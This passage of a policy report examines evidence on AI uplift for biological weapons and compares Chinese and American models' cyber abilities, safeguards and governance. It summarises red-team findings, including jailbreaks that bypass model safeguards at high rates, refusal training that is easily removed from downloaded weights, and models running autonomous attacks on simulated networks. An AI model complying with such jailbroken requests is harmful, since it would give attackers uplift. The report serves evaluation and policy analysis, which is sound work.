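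The danger also depends on how likely a novice is to succeed without AI, so even a precise ratio would not settle whether AI is dangerous. If one attempt in 100,000 would succeed using the internet alone, multiplying that chance by 2.62 still leaves it very small. But if AI also leads many more people to try, the total risk can grow by much more than a factor of 2.62. The trial couldn't measure whether AI has this effect, because everyone in it had agreed to attempt the tasks.

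The upper limit is therefore useful evidence that mid-2025 models don't greatly improve novices' performance on tasks like these. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for the most advanced models.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the manual skills for keeping cells alive or an expert's sense of why an experiment has failed. If making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, a text-based model can give only limited help.

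In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weak. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also asked three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

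Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Making an explosive requires different skills from growing a virus, and their case doesn't show whether a novice could have followed the models' instructions. In the Massachusetts trial, most people with newer models and no safety filters failed to complete even a simplified version of such work. However, five people completed it with only the internet, which counts against the view that novices can't acquire the skills without a teacher.

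*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024), an influential sceptical paper, argued that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That judgement about the models is now out of date, but some of the wider objections aren't. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) describe two that company tests had not answered: an attacker needs physical skills that a written test can't measure, and a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skills, and note that many people already have access to laboratories.

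Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the debate lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

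The cell-growing results fit their view of the basic skills, since more than half of the people without AI succeeded within eight weeks. But if novices can learn such skills from videos, AI may add less to the danger than its critics fear, even though the danger itself may be greater than sceptics think.

A reanalysis of the trial suggests that some participants failed because of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used conversation records and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so a lack of practical laboratory skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

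The notebooks, however, showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method, so the 12 who succeeded were 41 percent of those with a real chance. Many of the others had picked the wrong materials, a mistake they could have avoided at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled these people, and handle badly worded questions better.

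Better models might therefore have helped more people, though this is a prediction. The 29 may have been more careful or able than the other participants, in which case better advice would not have given the others the same success rate. Most of the 29 still failed. The reanalysis makes tacit knowledge a less complete explanation for the trial's result but does not rule it out.

### Novices or experts

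Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends on how the increase in their chance of success is measured, as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance from one in a million to four in a million, and a trained biologist's from 10 percent to 20 percent. The novice's chance has quadrupled and the biologist's has only doubled, but the biologist is the greater concern because their chance has risen by 10 percentage points, while the novice's is still close to zero. Studies that report only a ratio can easily make novices look like the greater danger.

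The evidence suggests that AI gives the most useful help to people with some training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more scientific expertise. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Some of those errors would have ruined the work, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

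The known cases of worrying use support the same conclusion. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. These are only the cases Anthropic found and chose to publish, and legitimate research can look similar, so they can't show how common misuse is or that novices aren't attempting it.

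Whether AI helps amateurs or trained people matters for the argument about Chinese models. The concern about lone amateurs depends on AI being able to replace years of training, and the evidence that it can is weak. People who already have the training would need less help from a model, but there are far fewer of them, and they are also the most likely to succeed without it.

### Whether the companies' tests measure the danger

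Governments rely heavily on tests that AI companies run on their own products. Ho and Berg examined eight companies' biological tests in June 2025 and found that most of those described publicly had become too easy. They argue that a low score is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret, because the questions leave out so much of the real work of making a biological weapon.

Ho and Berg also complained that companies explained too little about their other tests. In one trial, Anthropic had set its threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, so the threshold was apparently 125 percent, and Anthropic hadn't said whether a score above 100 was possible. Some secrecy protects dangerous information, but publishing the maximum score wouldn't reveal any. Companies may also prefer not to test too thoroughly, since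 a worrying result could delay a product. Ho and Berg nonetheless thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

Anthropic has since published more detail, including the scales its experts use. It distinguishes two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. Anthropic says it can't be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold, and applies safeguards as though it did. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be near the higher threshold and Mythos 5.1 to be below it.

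An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. But it objects that the judgement may depend on subjective grades from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by November the company was limiting that newer model to vetted organisations, partly because of its ability in biology. The restriction shows how seriously Anthropic takes the risk, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

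### What would settle the question

The most useful next study would repeat the Massachusetts trial with current models and many more people. If about 6.6 percent of the internet group again finished the tasks, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the original trial, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate. Easier tasks would require fewer people but would be less like the work of making a weapon.

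Such a trial would also test the two explanations for the 2025 result. If the main problem was bad advice, people with 2026 models should do much better than people with only the internet, but if it was poor hand skills, the gap should stay small however good the models become.

A future trial should include people with different levels of experience, such as biology undergraduates and working laboratory scientists, and compare each group with similar people who have only the internet. Public laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, even though the written evidence suggests that people with training get more from the models. Participants would also need to plan the whole project and combine its parts, which the Massachusetts trial didn't require. Some could use laboratory robots, since a model that can control one may make manual skill less important.

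No trial can safely reproduce every part of making a biological weapon. Volunteers will always work in a legal laboratory, which may exaggerate what an attacker could do, and for a limited time, which may understate it. Researchers can still agree beforehand how much uplift from AI would count as dangerous, so that nobody moves the threshold after seeing the result.

Trial results also arrive too slowly. The Massachusetts trial ended in August 2025, Hong and colleagues published it the following February, and the reanalysis appeared in November 2026. By then the models used in the trial were well out of date. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and Ho and Berg have suggested running such studies regularly, perhaps every six months. Because the tasks would be harmless, American and Chinese researchers could run the same trial and compare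 their results without exchanging anything dangerous.

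## How capable and how well guarded Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind American models, depending on the task and who runs the test. There seems to be no comparable figure for biology. Public tests measure how readily Chinese models answer dangerous biological questions, but not whether the answers would help anyone.

Most of the evidence comes from CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't a disinterested observer. When CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". But CAISI explains its methods in detail, and the British tests have given similar results.

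### How CAISI measures the lag

CAISI gives many models the same benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and treats the results like a class's exam scores. Its method, item response theory, comes from psychological and educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the problem is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given problem.

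CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 14, so on a problem that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI converts the difference into months by finding when the best American models reached the Chinese model's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so its capability lag was about eight months.

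DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The company chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to a list before seeing any results. CAISI also used some private problems. On a public test of fixing software bugs, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. Public problems can end up in a model's training data, so the private test is probably the better guide.

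CAISI's estimate of the lag still depends on which fields it chose and how it weighted them. It gave equal weight to five, including mathematics, where V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models, and cyberattacks, where it was far behind. Measuring only cyberattacks would have produced a different estimate.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI's first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found the largest gap in software engineering and cyberattacks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

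Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then. It scored 89.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5, the best American model. It was much further behind on tasks that take many steps, scoring 40.0 percent on a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5 for GPT-5 and 49.5 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

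By the summer of 2026 the gap was smaller. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cyberattacks it was about four months behind, with ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

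A lag of four months can still mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get toward turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 57.2 percent. The gap was this large because American models had improved very quickly that spring.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model between those dates. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, slightly more than it had in CAISI's earlier test. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,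 study shows* (2026). In 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so the average understates the danger. But the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

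### Whether a six-month lag still holds in cyberattacks

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded in their November report that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Government tests mostly support that conclusion. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

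The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The higher one comes from simulated network attacks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. UK AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the big improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

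Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, apparently did match much of it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the dangers of open models. But others also found a large improvement:

- CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.
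- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

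Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The House chairmen put the gap at five months because they count to late September, when Anthropic published its analysis.

| Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025), overall | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), short cyber tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
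| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026), cyber ability | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), simulated attacks | 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026), building attacks | 4 months | Fasano and colleagues |

The chairmen are therefore probably right about cyberattacks. But the lag was already about four months in June, so GLM-5.3 showed that Z.ai could keep up during very fast progress more than it shortened the lag. Irregular also found GLM-5.3 behind the leading models, so the United States still led.

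Price matters too, because an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far in the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What the models refuse to do

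Chinese developers' safeguards have improved since 2025, at least against crude misuse. In CAISI's first evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. The American models responded to 8 percent. In 2026, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests even when CAISI tried public jailbreaks.

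The safeguards were much less effective when the request looked like ordinary technical work. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their usual protections.

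CAISI asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

These results don't measure uplift, because CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. It recorded whether a model complied with a request and how many relevant keywords its answer contained. A fluent answer with a fatal mistake could therefore score higher than a shorter answer that solved the one problem a trained biologist was stuck on.

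The comparison with American models also reflects both how the models were trained and whether they had filters. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with separate filters that screen requests and answers. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers without such filters, because someone who downloaded them would run them that way. This is the right test of what a user can get from each model, but a poorer test of how carefully Chinese developers train their models, since an American model without its filters might also answer more often.

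The BBC reported in September 2026 that security researchers had got two Kimi models to give advice on biological weapons. Moonshot responded that it welcomed outside scrutiny and that its own tests had shown a high refusal rate (bdnews24.com, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026).

### How much Chinese models know about biology

Some older evidence suggests that Chinese models are closer to the frontier in biology than in cyberattacks. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested several models on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were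 within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

General science tests show the same pattern. On a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, but most strong models do well on this test, so it can't show much about which is better. On a harder set of science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Mythos Preview 83.0.

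A Chinese model might be nearly as useful as an American one to someone who mainly needed facts and advice on failed experiments. A long project would also require the model to keep track of many steps and notice its own omissions. Chinese models have been weaker than American ones at long tasks in programming and cyberattacks, which is some reason to expect the same in biology.

An uplift trial would be a better test, but published trials have mostly used American models. The exception, Reflection's small trial with Kimi K3, had no internet-only group, so no public trial appears to have compared people using a Chinese model with people using ordinary resources.

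CAISI is well placed to run such a trial. By December 2026, NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, was calling the centre CAISSI. NIST was also seeking comments, due by February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. A trial that followed the guide could use the same harmless tasks to compare Chinese models, American models and the internet alone.

### Why safeguards don't survive a download

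A developer's filters and monitoring software run on its own computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Refusal training comes with the download because it changes the weights. But users can change the weights again, and UK AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse. The House committees' estimate of a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3 is consistent with this.

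CAISI's safeguard results are therefore a minimum estimate of how often Chinese models will comply with harmful requests. CAISI left the models' refusal training intact and tried to get past it only with prompts. Someone who altered GLM-5.2's weights would probably find that it refused less often than in those tests.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 than Chinese developers usually had before. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company also held back the weights for two weeks for safety testing. But it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

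Such a delay can also give governments time to test a model while its developer can still hold back the weights. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment covered only cyberattacks, and no agreement required Moonshot to wait for the results or act on them.

Open models already pose a danger in cybersecurity. The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear how much the model added to the attacker's abilities.

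All of this is also true of American open-weight models. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss, just as Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3, and users can remove the safeguards from either. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities already available to the public. Replacing Chinese open models with American ones, as the House chairmen want, might protect businesses from foreign influence, but a terrorist could still download the American models.

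Developers of open models therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. The only dependable safeguards against a dangerous ability are withholding the weights or training a model that lacks the ability. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe, which is a serious limitation when nobody can recall the model.

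### What chip controls have achieved

The export controls have probably kept China short of compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

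Moonshot's lack of computing capacity, which suggests a chip shortage, gave it a reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. If other Chinese developers respond in the same way, chip controls could encourage open releases, which are the hardest to protect against misuse. The evidence is mostly one company's behaviour, and Beijing encourages open release for other reasons.

Chinese policy probably adds to the limits that American policy puts on China's compute. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington lets them buy, probably because Beijing wants them to use domestic chips. This slows China's progress somewhat now, but it gives Huawei customers and experience, which will make later export controls less effective.

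Chinese chips are already useful for running models. DeepSeek says it serves substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Running a model is easier to divide among many weaker chips than training one, because different chips can answer different users. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips to work together for weeks or months. It is still unclear whether Chinese chips can do that, and Meituan's model doesn't settle the question.

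It is hard to tell how much of the lag is due to the controls. Chinese models were behind before October 2022, and they might have stayed behind without the controls, because American companies had more money and a head start. Supporters can also point out that the controls have never been tested at full strength, because Chinese developers could rent large numbers of chips abroad until November 2026. The first models affected by the new rule on renting will probably appear in 2027. If the lag widens then, it will be better evidence for the controls than anything available now.

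### Distillation

Distillation may be one reason why Chinese models are only months behind despite having much less compute. The evidence that Chinese developers use distillation is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on familiar tests and worse on private ones, as a model might if it had learned to imitate good answers without acquiring all of the ability behind them. But training too closely to public tests would produce the same pattern.

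The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in cyberattacks. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which may leave Chinese developers with fewer good answers to copy. If so, safeguards on closed American models may also keep some dangerous knowledge out of Chinese models, in biology as well as in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's progress a month later suggests that any such protection doesn't last long, at least for cyberattacks.

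Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the lag, but stopping it completely would be hard. Every customer of an AI company receives its model's answers, and a Chinese developer can buy or collect those answers from someone else. Developers anywhere can also learn, without deception, from published research and other companies' open weights.

### Delaying a capability and preventing it

Chip controls and action against distillation can delay the day when a Chinese model gains a dangerous ability, but they are unlikely to prevent it, because the compute needed to reach that ability keeps falling. Suppose a Chinese developer has 7 percent of its American rival's compute and its supply never grows. It would need a fourteenfold improvement in efficiency to match the rival's present model, which would take about two years and five months at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and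 colleagues cite.

The lags that CAISI and UK AISI measured are much shorter, and fairly small given the large difference in compute. This may be partly because comparing two data centres exaggerates the difference between the countries, since Chinese developers have other sites and have rented chips abroad. Distillation and published research may account for the rest.

Running a model gets cheaper even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If the 13-fold rate also held for a dangerous task, one that costs $10,000 today would cost about $60 in two years. Part of the fall presumably comes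 from newer chips that China can't easily buy, so Chinese developers may benefit less. But someone misusing a downloaded model can run it in any country, on whatever chips are available there.

To keep Chinese models below a fixed level of ability, Washington would have to keep reducing the compute available to China as methods improved. It would also have to restrict every capable developer, because a dangerous model could spread once the first of them built one. Remler counted at least seven such developers in June 2026.

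A delay is still worth having, most clearly for models that nobody has released. If controls postpone a dangerous Chinese open-weight model by a year, people have another year without it. But the controls apply only to China, so if an American company published a model with the same dangerous ability during that year, terrorists could get it anyway.

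## Whether Beijing sees the same dangers

American export controls can delay a dangerous Chinese model, but only Chinese developers and officials can keep its weights off the internet. Chinese leaders talk about misuse and loss of control, and some of the country's best-known scientists have worried about both for years. But the rules that regulators enforce are mostly about political content, and no binding rule appears to require developers to test for biological misuse before publishing weights. Companies started to fill part of that gap themselves in late 2026.

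### What Xi and the regulators say

Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech in Shanghai to AI safety. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, quotes Xi urging countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xiao adds that the conference chair's statement called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and criminal networks that abuse AI.

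The speech addressed openness first. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and that an important Chinese regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis. This pairing lets a leader endorse both in a speech, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

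China's most specific official warnings about biology are in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, writes this guidance under the direction of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that AI could give extremists and terrorists access to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is very close to the American worry about non-state actors.

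TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed a year later. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether the technology will outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. But its opening principles call promoting AI innovation the "first priority". According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), companies and research institutes helped draft the framework. The law does not require developers to follow it.

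### What Chinese law requires before a release

China's binding rules apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Under the generative AI measures of 2023 and a 2024 standard called TC260-003, the process works roughly like this:

1. A company whose service could sway public opinion carries out a security assessment and files the details with the Cyberspace Administration.
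2. The assessment covers 31 listed risks, which range from subversion and discrimination to copyright infringement.
3. The company puts together a set of questions that the model ought to refuse, mostly on political and discriminatory content.
4. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them.

The standard also advises developers to watch for longer-term dangers, including help with making biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for them. An assessor could treat instructions for a weapon as a threat to national security, which is one of the listed risks, but a company could still pass without finding out how much its model helps with biology. China's Biosecurity Law forbids making biological weapons, but it targets attackers and doesn't specify what AI developers should test.

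The gap is wider for open weights. The 2023 measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the Chinese public, so a company could apparently publish weights for foreigners to download without going through the assessment. DeepSeek and Moonshot do run public services in China, but assessing a hosted service provides little information about the downloadable weights. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, specialists on Chinese AI debated whether Beijing has any way to catch a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights.

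Recent enforcement has concentrated on other problems. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links stricter enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and to new rules for particular industries. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led set of tests for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (made-up output). The state broadcaster CNR reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safeguards.

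China may tighten its AI rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials are preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, partly because of concern that AI could escape human control. The officials haven't given a timetable.

### What Chinese scientists advise

Chinese scientists have gone much further than the law. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, and a 2024 meeting in Beijing produced a list of red lines that no AI system should cross. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions two of them, copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. Another was substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. Chinese signatories of the dialogues'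 statements include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Xue, a professor at Tsinghua, chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. He argues that AI changes faster than governments can write rules, so they should regulate in small steps and revise often. He also argues that rivalry between the great powers is hindering common rules. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

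Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and that humans must make the final decisions about nuclear weapons.

These scientists have some influence. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes is a network of research bodies called CnAISDA. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Their appearances at international meetings helped make AI safety a respectable policy priority in China, although one second to economic growth.

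The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run an unofficial dialogue since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit these meetings with helping to prepare for the official talks in Geneva. The two sides have also published three reports on terminology, which are useful given Remler's complaint that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined.

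In the Tsinghua centre's collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao worries that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". American biosecurity specialists would disagree with little of this, but neither writer can commit the Chinese government to anything. Xiao calls this problem, which the United States also has, the "expertise-authority gap", since the people who understand frontier models mostly work for companies and universities while governments make the decisions.

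Siddiqui and colleagues offer some evidence that this is not all meant for foreign audiences. They compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, leaving out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the strong agreement was on matters like transparency, which doesn't show that the two countries agree about pathogens. The documents also date from early 2024 or before, and Trump has since withdrawn one of the main American ones.

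### Why growth usually comes first

Open release serves several of Beijing's aims, so restricting it would hinder them. One aim, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, is to cope with China's shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. When Chinese developers publish weights, programmers around the world improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to run them.

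Open weights also give Chinese users some independence. A ministry, a bank or the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. Open weights also spread Chinese influence abroad. Cheung and Wang quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which low prices and open release attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users.

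Chinese strategy also gives less prominence to artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most frightens Americans. Such a system could learn and reason across every field. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept. They concentrate on using AI in industry and government. This could make it hard to interest Beijing in a treaty on superintelligence, though it should matter less for an agreement on biological risks.

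The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) finds a cycle in which the Communist Party uses technology for growth when it feels behind and tightens control when it feels strong. If that is right, the longer American lead that McGuire wants could prompt Beijing to loosen its rules. But the cycle mainly concerns ideological control, so a party that tightened censorship might still do nothing about biological risks.

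### The debate over China's strongest models

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials began to consider limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about such limits and about tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Commerce Ministry was reportedly in charge.

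There are at least two explanations for this, and both may be true. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing saw Washington working with American companies to control dangerous tools such as Mythos, and wanted to be able to do the same. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes the talks as part of a wider effort to control Chinese technology companies, which includes new limits on outbound investment and an investigation of Manus, a start-up that had tried to leave the country. Only the first explanation has much to do with safety. A trade ministry is also an odd choice to lead a review of biological risk.

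Chinese legal scholars have been more concrete. At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- Developers could publish basic, general-purpose technology after filing with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would stay closed in principle, with limited exceptions.

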